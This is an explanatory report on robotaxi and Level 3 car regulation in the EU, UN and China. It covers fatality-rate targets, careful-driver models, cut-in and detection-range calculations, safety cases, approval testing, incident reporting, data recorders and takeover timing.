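The EU figure is 10⁻⁷ fatalities per hour of operation, or one death in ten million hours. It appears in a footnote to Regulation 2022/1426, where the European Commission calls it "indicative" and bases it on accident data for buses, coaches, lorries and cars in the EU. A manufacturer may use a different measure if it can show that its vehicle poses no unreasonable risk compared with similar transport. The Commission's amendment of March 2026 left the figure unchanged.

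The figure allows more deaths per kilometre for slower vehicles. It allows one death per 500 million kilometres for vehicles that average 50 km/h, and one per 250 million for city robotaxis that average 25 km/h.

It would also take years to check the figure by counting deaths. Suppose a company runs 1,500 robotaxis of one type, the most it may register in the EU in a year, for 16 hours a day. The fleet would drive about 8.8 million hours a year. At exactly the EU rate, the company should expect slightly less than one death a year and would have about a 40% chance of none. A fleet twice as dangerous would still have about a one-in-six chance of a year without a death.

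The company would need about 30 million hours without a death to show with 95% confidence that its vehicles met the limit, which would take this fleet nearly three and a half years. An authority that has to decide before the vehicles go on sale needs other evidence, which is one reason regulators ask for a safety case.

### One robotaxi, several verdicts

The same vehicle can pass one test and fail another. As an invented example, suppose a robotaxi fleet in a busy city causes 1.2 deaths per ten million hours. On the same streets, human drivers as a whole cause 2.0, and careful, attentive ones cause 0.8. The fleet would pass a test that requires it to be safer than human drivers as a whole but fail one that requires it to match careful, attentive ones.

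| Test | Point of comparison | Verdict on the robotaxi |
|---|---|---|
| EU definition, read as the average driver | 2.0 deaths | Passes |
| EU indicative figure | 1.0 death | Misses it |
| Competent and careful driver (UN), or qualified and attentive driver (China) | 0.8 deaths | Fails |
| US law | No set number | Depends on whether NHTSA finds a defect that poses an unreasonable risk |

Now suppose the company moves the fleet to a quiet suburb, where it causes 0.7 deaths per ten million hours and careful drivers cause 0.4. The fleet now meets the EU figure without driving any better, but it still falls short of the careful-driver benchmark. An absolute rate is easier to state, but a company can meet it by choosing safer roads. A human benchmark accounts for road conditions, as long as someone can measure how people drive on those roads.

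In the US, NHTSA could seek a recall of an automated fleet even if it caused far fewer deaths than careful drivers do. If the vehicles failed to stop for school buses, for example, the agency could treat that fault as a safety defect.

Both the EU rules and UN Regulation 157 define unreasonable risk by the "overall level of risk". On its own, that definition would let very safe motorway driving make up for poor driving near schools. Both prevent this by requiring the system to obey traffic law, and Regulation 157 also forbids preventable collisions. The February draft of China's standard also required compliance with traffic law.

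### Why the human driver is hard to measure

A driverless fleet's crash rate is hard to compare with that of human drivers because the two sets of records count different crashes. In the US, a robotaxi company must report a scrape that causes $1,500 of damage, while many human drivers settle a scrape like that privately without telling the police. Comparing all reported crashes would therefore make the robotaxis look worse than they are.

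Other differences favour the robotaxis. A company may keep its vehicles off motorways or stop service in snow, while the human figures include driving on all roads and in all weather. A fair comparison has to match the streets, time of day and type of vehicle. Limiting the comparison to serious crashes makes the data more reliable but leaves far fewer crashes to count.

Even perfectly matched crash records would cover all drivers, but the comparison needs only careful ones. No register lists careful drivers. A researcher can remove crashes in which police recorded alcohol or speeding, but police often cannot tell whether a driver was distracted. The researcher also needs to know how far the sober and attentive drivers travelled, which crash reports do not show.

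UN experts have not settled on one method for showing that a system meets the careful-driver requirement. A proposed explanation of the requirement, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, describes the driver as a "general concept" for comparison. Under the proposal, manufacturers should explain how they apply this concept and allow for differences between countries. They may compare the system with a reference driver, assess its behaviour, or combine several methods, and no method is presumed better than the others.

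This is realistic, since a motorway lorry and a city robotaxi need different evidence. But it also means two manufacturers could measure different things and both claim to match a careful driver.

### A careful driver in numbers

Regulation 157 avoids the problem of crash records by comparing the system with a simulated driver. Its guidance contains two model drivers for motorway situations, and the system must prevent any collision that a model driver could have prevented. Collisions that the model driver would not have avoided count as unpreventable, although the drafters expected automated systems to avoid some of them.

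A car is driving itself at 60 km/h when a van doing 30 km/h moves in front of it from the next lane. The gap between them shrinks by 8.3 metres every second.

The first model driver reacts only by braking:

1. The van moves more than 37.5 centimetres from the centre of its lane. The model treats anything less as normal wandering.
2. The driver takes 0.4 seconds to recognise the risk.
3. Another 0.75 seconds pass before the car begins to slow down.
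4. Braking builds up over 0.6 seconds to 0.774 g, or about 7.6 metres per second squared (m/s²), on a road with good grip.

The car gets almost 10 metres closer to the van before it starts to slow, and another 7 metres closer before it matches the van's speed. The model driver therefore needs a gap of roughly 17 metres when the van starts to move over. The driver hits the van if the gap is 10 metres but avoids it if the gap is 20 metres, so the system must also avoid it at 20 metres.

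The second model driver anticipates trouble and brakes only as hard as necessary. This driver also has a reaction time of 0.75 seconds, brakes comfortably at 4 m/s² and can brake at up to 6 m/s² in an emergency. Two scores between 0 and 1 determine how hard:

- The proactive score (PFS) rises if the car might be unable to stop in time should the van brake hard.
- The critical score (CFS) rises if the car is about to hit the van at their present speeds.

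If the critical score (CFS) is zero, the driver brakes at 4 × PFS m/s². If it is above zero, the driver brakes at (4 + 2 × CFS) m/s², so a score of 0.5 gives 5 m/s².

The proactive score starts from a safe distance. With the car's speed *v* and the van's speed *w* in metres per second, that distance is:

0.75*v* + *v*²/(2 × 4) − *w*²/(2 × 7) + 2

The first two terms are the distances the car travels while the driver reacts and then brakes comfortably to a stop. The third is the distance the van travels if it brakes at 7 m/s², and the last is a 2-metre margin. In the example, the result is 44 metres. The score deducts another 2 metres from the actual gap, so the driver starts braking when the gap falls below about 46 metres.

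For the same car and van, the formulas give these responses:

| Gap to the van | How hard the second model driver brakes |
|---|---|
| More than 46 m | Not at all |
| 39.5 m | 2 m/s² |
| 15 to 33 m | 4 m/s² |
| 13.5 m | 5 m/s² |
| 12 m or less | 6 m/s² |

Both models assume an attentive driver, but the first brakes hard once danger is close, while the second brakes earlier and more gently. The models may differ on whether a particular collision was preventable, so even a precise definition of a careful driver involves a choice.

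**The binding rule**

The main text of Regulation 157 also has a shorter, binding rule for cut-ins. It uses the time to collision, which is the gap divided by the speed at which it is closing. The system must avoid the van if, when the van's front tyre is 30 centimetres over the lane marking, the time to collision is more than:

closing speed / (2 × 6) + 0.35 seconds

The first part allows for braking at 6 m/s². The 0.35 seconds cover the system's reaction and the build-up of braking force. Either model driver needs far longer to react. In the example, the limit is 1.04 seconds, or a gap of 8.7 metres. The rule applies only if the van keeps a steady speed and its sideways movement was visible for at least 0.72 seconds beforehand.

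The EU uses a similar formula for fully automated vehicles but allows 0.1 seconds less. A robotaxi closing on the van at 30 km/h must avoid it if the time to collision is more than 0.94 seconds, a gap of just under 8 metres. For a bus with standing or unbelted passengers, the limit is 1.9 seconds, or about 16 metres, because hard braking could throw people to the floor. The EU assumes the bus brakes at 2.4 m/s² when another vehicle cuts in, but at 6 m/s² for a pedestrian or cyclist.

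In towns and the countryside, EU rules also require a vehicle travelling at up to 60 km/h to avoid a pedestrian who crosses in plain view at up to 5 km/h, or a cyclist at up to 15 km/h. If the person is hidden, for example by a parked van, the vehicle must slow by at least 20 km/h before any collision. Regulation 157 has the same rule for a pedestrian in plain view, although the systems it covers work only on roads that ban pedestrians.

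### Seeing far enough to stop

Regulation 157 sets a minimum forward detection range for each top speed, based on braking at 5 m/s², so that the system detects obstacles in time. The range is the distance at which the system can reliably recognise an object, even after its sensors have aged.

The braking distance is the speed squared, divided by twice the braking rate. At 120 km/h (33.3 m/s) and a braking rate of 5 m/s², this is 33.3² / (2 × 5), or about 111 metres. The table compares this distance with the required range.

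| Top speed | Required range | Braking distance at 5 m/s² | Distance left | Time left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 km/h | 46 m | 28 m | 18 m | 1.1 s |
| 80 km/h | 60 m | 49 m | 11 m | 0.5 s |
| 100 km/h | 90 m | 77 m | 13 m | 0.5 s |
| 120 km/h | 130 m | 111 m | 19 m | 0.6 s |
| 130 km/h | 150 m | 130 m | 20 m | 0.5 s |

The June 2026 approval draft of China's standard contained very similar figures for Level 3 cars:

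- The system had to detect objects at least 50 metres ahead at speeds up to 60 km/h, and 130 metres ahead at 120 km/h.
- It had to cover 9 metres to each side.
- Sideways acceleration in a lane change could not exceed 1 m/s².
- Braking at 5 m/s² was the threshold for an emergency manoeuvre.

At 60 km/h, the Chinese draft left 22 metres, or 1.3 seconds, after braking. This is about a quarter of a second more than Regulation 157 does. At 120 km/h, the two requirements are identical. The binding values for manufacturers are in the final text of GB 44721-2026.

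A person needs more than half a second to start slowing the car. The first model driver takes 1.15 seconds, and at 120 km/h the car travels 38 metres in that time. With braking at 5 m/s², it would stop after 149 metres in total, 19 metres beyond the 130-metre range. The range is long enough only because an automated system can react faster than a person.

Regulation 157 treats a collision as imminent when braking below 5 m/s² cannot prevent it, and the system may then make an emergency manoeuvre. A car on a dry road can brake harder than 5 m/s². Once braking has built up to the first model driver's 7.6 m/s², the car needs only about 73 metres to stop from 120 km/h.

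On a slippery road the reserve disappears. If ice limited braking to 3 m/s², a car with a 130-metre detection range and a half-second reaction time would have to slow to about 95 km/h to be sure of stopping in time. Regulation 157 requires the system to lower its maximum speed in such conditions.

**Following and changing lanes**

Regulation 157 requires a car travelling at 60 km/h to stay at least 1.6 seconds, or 27 metres, behind the vehicle in front. A bus or heavy lorry at that speed must stay at least 2.4 seconds, or 40 metres, behind. Above 60 km/h, the minimum distances in national law apply.

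For lane changes, Regulation 157 requires the same 9-metre side detection range as the Chinese draft, measured from the centre of the car. With lanes about 3.6 metres wide, this covers the next two lanes on that side, so the system can detect another vehicle heading for the same gap. Under Regulation 157, the system should also aim to keep sideways acceleration to no more than 1 m/s², beyond what a bend causes. At that limit, crossing one lane takes at least 3.8 seconds.

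The system must also consider traffic coming from behind. It should aim not to make an approaching driver slow down. If traffic makes slowing unavoidable, that driver must not need to brake harder than 3 m/s², and the gap must never fall below the distance the automated car covers in one second.

If the system detects no vehicle behind it, it must assume that one is approaching from just beyond its view at 30 km/h above the speed limit or at 160 km/h, whichever is lower. A car that pulls out at 100 km/h on a road with a 130 km/h limit must therefore be able to detect vehicles about 81 metres behind it.

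### Whose safety counts?

A system could reduce total deaths by protecting its passengers at the expense of people outside. If a risk to human life is unavoidable, the EU rules prohibit the system from weighing people by personal characteristics or treating people outside the vehicle as less important than those inside. China's test and Regulation 157 also cover both occupants and other road users.

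In May 2026 Sentient Futures, a non-profit concerned with animals and AI, proposed that UN experts include animals in the definition of "other road user". The experts noted that the draft of Regulation 185 already listed animal behaviour in as much detail as that of pedestrians and cyclists, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Some asked whether vehicles would then have to respond to insects. The experts left the definition for a later meeting.

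### How much should officials decide?

Sidley's criticism of words such as "reasonable" and "sufficient" in the Chinese draft also applies to the UN rules. Sidley notes that the draft of GTR 26 has no objective, quantitative performance requirements. Under that draft, for example, the system's driving "shall not cause a collision", but there are no speeds or distances at which a system must be able to avoid one.

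Vague criteria make it hard for a manufacturer to predict whether its vehicle will be approved. A company can measure a stopping distance before it applies, but it cannot know whether an official will find its evidence sufficient. Two officials may reach different conclusions about similar vehicles, and a rejected company may struggle to show that the decision was wrong. An authority could also use vague criteria to favour domestic companies covertly.

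The EU also gives officials wide discretion in some areas. For automated parking, it lists the test scenarios but lets the approval authority set the detailed pass and fail criteria.

The UN negotiators deliberately chose flexibility. Japan's representative, who co-chaired the expert group, told WP.29 in March 2026 that the new texts rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests.

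If a regulation specifies exact tests, a company can tune its system to pass them without making it safer in other situations. No list of tests can cover every situation on the road, and limits written for today's vehicles may not suit later designs. GTR 26 also leaves the choice of technology to manufacturers, so a system with fewer or cheaper sensors can qualify if it is safe enough.

Flexibility is easier to justify for unusual situations than for common ones. Every robotaxi in busy traffic will meet cars that cut in and pedestrians who step into the road. The EU has numerical limits for both, even though its rules cover vehicles as different as city robotaxis and driverless lorries. China could have done the same for Level 4, and Sidley's criticism is fair on this point.

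Numerical criteria alone would not be enough, because a system could pass every cut-in test and still drive into a flooded underpass. An authority needs the power to reject such a system even if no test covers floods. The EU's method is a sensible compromise. Its figures for common situations apply by default, but a manufacturer may depart from them if it documents its assumptions, shows that the vehicle is still free of unreasonable risk, and supports this with in-service data.

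## How must a manufacturer prove safety, before and after sale?

To sell a robotaxi in China or the EU, a manufacturer must pass three checks: an audit of how the company manages safety, an examination of its safety case, and tests of the vehicle. UN Regulation 185 and GTR 26 include the same three checks. After sale, the EU requires the manufacturer to report serious crashes without delay, certain other problems within a month, and the rest once a year. China is still preparing its national rules on incidents.

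The audit covers the manufacturer's safety management system, which is its processes for finding and controlling risk from design to the end of a vehicle's use. Auditors might ask who can stop a software release, or how a passenger's complaint reaches the engineers. The manufacturer must also show, in a safety case, that a particular vehicle is safe enough for the streets where it will drive.

Suppose a company has built a driverless robotaxi and wants to run it in Shenzhen, Tokyo and Hamburg.

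### One hazard in a safety case

One of the hazards the company has to deal with is a pedestrian who walks out from behind a parked van. Under the EU's 20 km/h rule for hidden pedestrians, the company's reasoning might look like this:

- The claim is that the robotaxi, driving at 30 km/h, will slow by at least 20 km/h before it can hit a pedestrian who walks out at 5 km/h.
- The argument is that the robotaxi stays 1.7 metres away from parked vehicles, so the pedestrian needs 1.2 seconds to reach its path. The robotaxi starts to brake 0.1 seconds after the pedestrian comes into view and reaches its full braking of 6 m/s² 0.3 seconds later. By the time the pedestrian is in its path, it has slowed by 21 km/h.
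- The evidence consists of track tests with a moving dummy, simulations at other speeds and in other light, brake tests on wet roads, and logs from road trials that show how far the robotaxi stayed from parked cars.

The example is invented, but it uses the braking figures assumed in the EU rules for when another road user cuts in front of a robotaxi.

A good examiner would test each assumption. If the system needs 0.3 seconds to react at night instead of 0.1, the robotaxi slows by only 17 km/h and the claim fails. On a narrow street where it passes 1 metre from the van, it slows by 10 km/h and hits the pedestrian at 20 km/h. A child who runs out at 10 km/h reaches the robotaxi's path in 0.6 seconds, when the robotaxi has slowed by less than 8 km/h.

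The company could respond by making the robotaxi drive more slowly on narrow streets. At 10 km/h, it would stop just in time for the pedestrian 1 metre away. The company would then need evidence that the robotaxi recognises narrow streets reliably. The company could also exclude such streets from the operational design domain.

### China: two inspections and three kinds of test

For Shenzhen, the company needs MIIT's approval under GB 44721-2026. According to SESEC, the audit covers the company's safety policy, how it controls risk and how it learns from problems. An independent laboratory runs the tests.

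The three checks date from the February draft. IGARR's *China* (2026), a notice about that draft, lists an assessment of "maintenance requirements", an assessment of the safety case, and then conformity tests. "Maintenance" is probably a mistranslation of the Chinese word for assurance.

Under the safety-case annex in the drafts, the company would list hidden pedestrians as a hazard and the distance from parked cars as a way to reduce the risk. It would also have to explain why a remaining risk of hitting someone at 9 km/h is acceptable.

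The laboratory tests follow three recommended standards, according to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards*:

| Standard | Where the test takes place | What it could show about the parked van |
|---|---|---|
| GB/T 47025 | Simulation | How the result changes with the van's position and the pedestrian's speed |
| GB/T 41798 | Test track | Whether the real sensors and brakes are as quick as the company claims |
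| GB/T 44719 | Public road | Whether the robotaxi keeps its distance from parked cars in ordinary traffic |

Simulations, track tests and road tests make up for one another's weaknesses. A simulation can cover thousands of variations but may leave out a delay in a real camera. A track test includes that delay, but testers have time for only a few variations. Road tests show normal driving, but testers can't safely send a pedestrian out in front of the vehicle.

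China may soon require another test before a manufacturer can get approval. Under the draft revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law, a qualified institution would have to test whether an automated vehicle obeys traffic rules. In September 2026 the authorities published a draft mandatory standard that appears to supply the test method. It would take effect twelve months after they issue the final version.

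A separate set of six draft guidance documents covers artificial intelligence in vehicles, including one on testing end-to-end driving systems. The public can comment on these drafts until 10 December 2026.

### Regulation 185 and GTR 26: the safety case at the centre

In Tokyo, the company could seek approval under Regulation 185 once it is in force, if Japan applies it. GTR 26 covers the same subject. GlobalAutoRegs lists its main elements as a safety management system, a safety case, monitoring after sale, and tests in simulation, on a track and in the real world.

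Sidley calls the safety case the "center of gravity" of the draft GTR. The manufacturer uses the safety case to show that it has defined its safety goals, dealt with the hazards and tested the system enough for its intended use. Authorities then judge whether the evidence, including the simulations, is suitable, and may ask for demonstrations, audits or more tests. For example, if the manufacturer had measured the system's 0.1-second reaction time only in simulation, the authority could ask for a track demonstration.

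**The guidance document**

The UN experts' guidance document should help manufacturers, authorities and inspection bodies apply both texts the same way, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

The document covers how to structure a safety case, run confirmatory tests and judge whether a simulation is credible. GlobalAutoRegs reports that it also contains templates for incident reports and thresholds for what counts as a critical occurrence.

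The UN working party on automated vehicles adopted the guidance in September 2026, and experts revised it again for WP.29's November session. One addition explains that a system performing the driving task in "real time" may combine what its sensors detect with background information such as a map. Our robotaxi could use a map of narrow streets to decide where to slow down.

Because the guidance is not binding, an authority could accept a safety case with a different structure.

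The underlying rules may also change. A May 2026 list of topics for later revision, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, includes the requirements for safety cases, data recorders and monitoring after sale.

### The EU: certificate, documents and witnessed tests

For Hamburg, the company needs approval under EU Regulation 2022/1426. It must first get a certificate for its safety management system. The certificate is valid for up to three years. To get it, the company must show the authority that it has effective processes, training and tools, and that its staff use them. It also needs regular independent audits of its processes, for example every two years.

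Under the European Commission's amendment of March 2026, the manufacturer must make arrangements with every organisation that helps to develop, build or deploy the system; the rule previously mentioned only suppliers. A contractor that looked after robotaxis in service would now have to meet many of the same safety management requirements as the manufacturer.

**What the company has to show**

The company submits a short description of the system and a fuller set of technical documents. It may keep its most confidential analysis on its own premises but must let the authority inspect it there. The company and the authority must each keep their material for at least ten years after production of the model ends.

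The authority examines how the company looked for hazards. One method starts with a possible accident, such as hitting the parked van, and works back to possible causes, such as a slow reaction at night. Another starts with a failing part, such as a dirty camera, and works forward to the consequences.

The EU also requires the company to show that the robotaxi does not increase risk compared with human driving, both overall and in each safety-relevant scenario.

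**What the authority tests**

The authority carries out or witnesses tests on a track and on the road. It chooses the combinations of speed, road curvature and other conditions, so the company cannot prepare for a single known setting. The European Commission's minimum list, where the situations are relevant to the vehicle, includes:

- keeping in lane for at least five minutes, with a car and a motorcycle nearby
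- stopping behind a vehicle that brakes at 6 m/s² or more
- avoiding a pedestrian who crosses at 5 km/h, including when there are objects such as a ball or shopping bag nearby
- turning right across the path of a cyclist riding at 15 km/h
- passing over a manhole cover or small branch without braking harder than 5 m/s²
- responding to roadworks, traffic lights and instructions from police officers.

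The manhole test matters because a system that brakes for everything could cause a crash behind it.

The authority also simulates faults. It might disconnect a sensor or send a false signal to see whether the robotaxi reacts as the manufacturer predicted in its safety case.

Simulation can supplement these tests but not replace them. The company must check its software for errors, identify which inputs affect the results most and compare the simulation with real measurements. It must also estimate the uncertainty in the results and add a safety margin where necessary. The pedestrian claim has a margin of only 1 km/h, so even a small error in the simulated braking would matter.

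Approval does not transfer responsibility to the authority. The manufacturer remains responsible for the system's safety throughout its life.

### Incidents after sale

The FIA, an international federation of motoring clubs, welcomed the new UN rules. In its *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), its advocacy director, Stefano Ammirati, called them a beginning and not the "definitive validation of this technology". He said the true test would come from experience on the road, and that the rules should change as evidence accumulates.

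This view is sensible because a company can know so little in advance. The pedestrian claim depends on how people behave around parked vans in Hamburg, and a few months of trials may not include a pedestrian who runs.

**What the EU requires**

EU rules set three deadlines for fully automated vehicles:

| What happened | When the manufacturer must report it |
|---|---|
| A collision while the system was on that caused an injury needing medical help, an airbag deployment or damage above a certain threshold | Without delay |
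| The robotaxi drove outside its design conditions, or failed to reach a safe stop when it needed to, and the manufacturer has to correct the problem | Within one month |
| Other safety-related events, such as cyberattacks, tampering, misuse and repair problems | In the annual report |

The annual report also includes events the manufacturer has already reported. Unlike US crash reports, it gives figures per hour of operation or per kilometre, so readers can compare small fleets with large ones.

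The manufacturer must show in the annual report that the robotaxi is performing as well as the authority expected at approval. If the manufacturer predicted one emergency stop every thousand hours in its safety case and the fleet averages ten, it must explain the difference. Authorities can ask for the underlying data.

EU reporting can also cover events without a crash, because the definition of a non-critical occurrence includes an emergency manoeuvre that prevented a collision. Authorities could therefore learn that a robotaxi repeatedly brakes hard for pedestrians even if it has not hit anyone.

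**China and the United Nations**

MIIT is still developing supporting rules on incident management and data, according to SESEC. Meanwhile, local rules cover some of the vehicles already on the road. Shanghai's measures for testing and demonstration, for example, require a company to suspend activities immediately and report certain serious crashes.

GTR 26 requires monitoring and reporting, and Sidley explains that both are closely linked to the safety case. Information from road use should show whether the safety case's original claims still hold.

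UN experts are discussing which measurements would give the earliest warning. At an October 2026 meeting, the European Commission presented research on data from 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes, GlobalAutoRegs reports. The best measure in the summary was the distance to the vehicle in front, which scored 0.883. This means it would rank a crash as riskier than a sample of normal driving about 88% of the time. Time to collision scored 0.832.

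The result is promising, but the data came from human drivers. An automated system reacts faster, so a gap that is dangerous for a person may be less dangerous for the system. The researchers plan to study more datasets.

The Commission also wants manufacturers to have an emergency recovery plan for failures that affect a whole fleet, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Every robotaxi of one type may run the same software, so a faulty update could stop hundreds of them at once.

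### What the data recorder stores

China has mandatory standards for two kinds of recorder that help investigators after a crash. A driving data recorder (GB 44497-2024) stores what the automated system was doing, and an event data recorder (GB 39732-2020) stores details of the crash itself.

In the EU, the driving data recorder in a robotaxi must log:

- when the system switched on or off
- requests to a remote operator and the operator's responses
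- the start and end of an emergency manoeuvre
- any collision the vehicle detected
- the start of a minimal risk manoeuvre and the moment the vehicle reached a safe stop
- failures of the system or the vehicle
- lane changes, but in most cases only if they happened in the 30 seconds before certain other events, such as a collision.

Each entry includes the date, time, location, software version and, where appropriate, the reason for the event. The European Commission recommends enough memory for 2,500 entries, or about six months of use. This is an average of 14 entries a day, so a robotaxi that operates for long hours each day could fill the memory sooner. When the memory is full, the recorder overwrites the oldest entries first. The data must survive a crash of a specified severity and remain readable if the vehicle loses its main power.

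Investigators could use these records to show that the robotaxi detected a collision with the pedestrian and then stopped. To tell whether it reacted in 0.1 or 0.3 seconds, they would need finer data from the event data recorder or the company's own sensor logs, because the times in these records may be wrong by up to a second.

The UN is still developing its recorder rules. A new expert group, whose first session was due on 30 November 2026, plans to work on event data recorders for automated vehicles and on how data can survive a fire after a crash. The United Kingdom has also asked what a driverless vehicle should record after it leaves the conditions it was designed for.

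### Software updates

A software update can undermine a safety case even if the hardware stays the same. Suppose an update makes the robotaxi produce fewer false alarms but take 0.2 seconds longer to recognise a pedestrian. The claim about the parked van would no longer be true, even if the robotaxi drove more smoothly in every other situation.

The EU requires manufacturers to follow UN Regulation 156, which covers how they manage software updates. The manufacturer must give software relevant to approval an identification number, and change that number if a new version alters how the system works in a way that matters for approval. It must also notify the authority of changes to the sensors or their installation, which the authority then assesses.

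China's GB 44496-2024 requires a similar management system for updates and sets technical requirements for the vehicle. The UN working party agreed in September on amendments to Regulation 156 that deal with software identification and updates.

### Powers to suspend or withdraw approval

An EU authority may check a company's safety management system at any time. If it finds a major failure that the company does not correct immediately, it must withdraw the system's certificate. The robotaxi's approval may then end too, if the vehicle no longer meets the conditions for approval. A company could therefore lose approval because of poor safety management, even if none of its robotaxis had crashed.

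China's draft Road Traffic Safety Law would let the authorities suspend or prohibit the use of an automated driving system that poses a road safety risk. They could also order a recall or repairs. Until the legislature passes the law, the authorities have to rely on existing powers, including powers over products that fail a mandatory standard.

Under the UN's 1958 Agreement, a country that finds that a vehicle does not match its approval must tell the authority that granted it. That authority must make sure the manufacturer corrects the problem, and the country that found it may prohibit sales in the meantime. GTR 26 leaves enforcement to national law.

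### Can a safety case mislead its examiner?

The company that wants approval also writes the safety case. It knows the system far better than the examiner, and it chooses which arguments and evidence to present. An examiner without the right skills might check that every section is complete but miss a false assumption about a camera's reaction time. The company may also wrongly convince itself that the system is safe if its engineers look only for supporting evidence.

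This has happened in aviation. In 2006, a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found in 2009 that the aircraft's safety case had missed serious dangers. Many of those involved had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and treated the safety case as paperwork.

The EU tries to prevent this by requiring assessors to have expertise in two international standards, one on hazards from faults and the other on hazards that arise when everything works as designed. A slow reaction at night would be the second kind. The authority also chooses test conditions and inserts faults. But it spot-checks the safety argument, so it may never read the page about parked vans.

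China's main safeguard is testing by an independent laboratory. The standard scenarios make it harder for a company to choose only favourable tests, although it can study the published methods beforehand. Inspectors still need to judge hazards the tests do not cover.

Regulation 185 sets competence requirements for the authorities that grant approvals. These authorities can also request more tests, and the guidance document should help those with less experience. The Commission's proposal to harmonise audits could reduce the differences between countries.

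End-to-end systems will make the examiner's job harder, because the company may be unable to explain why the robotaxi stopped for one pedestrian and not another. The company would then have to rely more on test results to argue that the robotaxi is safe.

Independent tests protect well against false claims, but only about hazards that somebody thought to test. For other hazards, authorities depend on evidence from after sale. The EU's requirement to compare performance on the road with the original assessment is therefore particularly valuable, provided the authority has staff who can recognise when a company's explanation for a discrepancy is wrong.

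## How must a Level 3 car hand control back to its driver?

A Level 3 car must warn its driver, keep driving while the driver gets ready, and stop by itself if nobody takes over. Under UN Regulation 157, the warning must become stronger within 4 seconds, and the car must normally wait at least 10 seconds before it begins to stop. China's GB 44721-2026 follows a similar sequence but is stricter about training users and where the car stops. Regulation 185 leaves more to the manufacturer's safety case, and US federal law sets no takeover time.

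The commuter from the first example is now on an open motorway, and her car is driving itself at 120 km/h while she watches a film on its central screen.

### Before the car drives itself

Under Regulation 157, the system is off each time she starts the car, and she has to switch it on deliberately. UNECE's 2023 text allows it to start driving only if all these conditions hold:

- She is in the driver's seat, has fastened her seat belt and is available to take over.
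- The system has checked itself and found no failure that affects safety.
- The driving data recorder is working.
- The weather and the road suit the system, and the road is of the motorway type.

If one of these conditions no longer holds, the car must normally ask the driver at once to take over. A broken data recorder is enough to end the automated part of the trip, even on a clear road.

The driver also needs to know whether the system has switched on. If she wrongly believes it has, she may look away while nobody is driving. Regulation 157 requires a dedicated symbol and a second signal that she can notice out of the corner of her eye, such as a light on the steering wheel rim. According to Sidley, the draft of GTR 26 required "immediate feedback" on whether an attempt to activate the system had succeeded.

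**Training**

The main text of Regulation 157 does not require manufacturers to train drivers. The newer UN rules require clear guidance on how a system works and what its limits are. The FIA welcomed this, because a car that can drive itself safely in a test may still confuse an ordinary owner.

China goes further by requiring users to complete training and confirm that they have read the instructions before they use the system, and to renew that confirmation later. Manufacturers should check the final text for the renewal interval. They must provide the required information about the system in manuals, on websites and on the car's displays, as China Daily's *China unveils first mandatory safety rules for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports. MIIT's stated aim, according to Ma, is to prevent misuse and over-reliance.

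*Chinese Automated Driving Standards* explains that the draft revision of China's Road Traffic Safety Law would add a duty to train owners and to supply manuals and videos that cover emergencies. That duty would not extend to a friend who borrows the car. The car could prompt each new driver to confirm that they have read the material, but people often confirm this after only scrolling through.

### Monitoring the driver

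UN Regulation 157 has separate rules for the driver's presence and availability. The car must issue a takeover request if the driver leaves the seat for more than one second or unbuckles the seat belt.

Availability is harder to detect, because a person can be in the seat, belted and asleep. The car has to look for signs such as blinking, open eyes, deliberate head or body movements, or use of a control that only the driver can reach. It must have detected at least two of these signs within the last 30 seconds. Otherwise, it must warn the driver immediately. If the warning continues for 15 seconds without a suitable response, the car must issue a takeover request.

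If she falls asleep just after the car has confirmed both signs, the car may take 30 seconds to detect it and another 15 to issue a request. It then waits at least 10 seconds before it starts braking, which takes another 8.3 seconds from 120 km/h at 4 m/s². In total, the car travels almost 2 kilometres in just over a minute while the fallback user is asleep. The system is still driving during that minute, so the danger is that something else goes wrong. A manufacturer may use shorter intervals and has to justify the ones it chooses.

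These signs can show that the driver is awake, but not that she is sober. They also can't show that she is aware of the traffic around her, because a person absorbed in a film blinks and moves her head too.

China's standard requires similar continuous checks. Public summaries such as SESEC's describe the duty but omit the binding time limits, which are in the final text.

### The takeover request

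Regulation 157 distinguishes events the car knows about in advance, such as the commuter's exit, from those it does not, such as roadworks, bad weather, missing lane markings, an approaching ambulance or a load falling from a lorry.

For a planned event, the car must signal the driver to take over early enough that it can still stop before reaching the event if the driver does nothing. For an unplanned event, or any failure that prevents the system from meeting the regulation, it must signal the driver as soon as it detects the problem.

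A car may also hand over control in response to police instructions. Under guidance that the United Kingdom proposed for Regulation 185 in April 2026, an automated system needs a strategy for responding when an officer tells the car to pull over or avoid a road. If the system has a fallback user, the strategy may be to give that person control, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

The request to take over begins with a visual signal plus a sound, a vibration or both. The car must show a picture of hands on a steering wheel and immediately stop any film playing on its own screens. A film on the driver's phone would keep playing.

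The car must escalate its request for the driver to take over no later than 4 seconds after the request starts. From then on, a moving car must use a warning the driver can feel, such as a vibrating seat or short jolts of the brakes, and the stronger warning must continue until the request ends.

China's requirements have the same 4-second limit, although this still needs to be confirmed in the final text. The figure probably comes from Regulation 157, which was also the source of the lane-keeping limits in China's February draft.

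Regulation 185 relies more on the safety case than on fixed limits like these, so a manufacturer would have to show that its own takeover period is long enough.

This flexibility is reasonable because Regulation 185 also covers city streets, where 10 seconds may be too short for a driver to make sense of a crowded junction. But a fixed minimum has the advantage that manufacturers cannot argue it down.

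### A missed request at 120 km/h

At 120 km/h, the commuter's car travels 33.3 metres every second. The table shows what happens under Regulation 157 if she never responds and the car keeps its speed until it starts the minimal risk manoeuvre.

| Time after the request | Distance covered | What the car does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 0 m | Gives the first warning and stops the film |
| 4 s | 133 m | Must have escalated the warning by now |
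| 10 s | 333 m | May begin the minimal risk manoeuvre |
| 13 s | 415 m | May normally begin a lane change towards a safer place |
| 18.3 s | 472 m | Comes to a standstill, if it has braked at 4 m/s² throughout |

The car would have to issue the request at least 472 metres before her exit. With gentler braking at 2 m/s², it would need 611 metres.

The 10 seconds are a minimum, and the regulation sets no general maximum. A manufacturer could let the warning run longer if the system was still driving safely.

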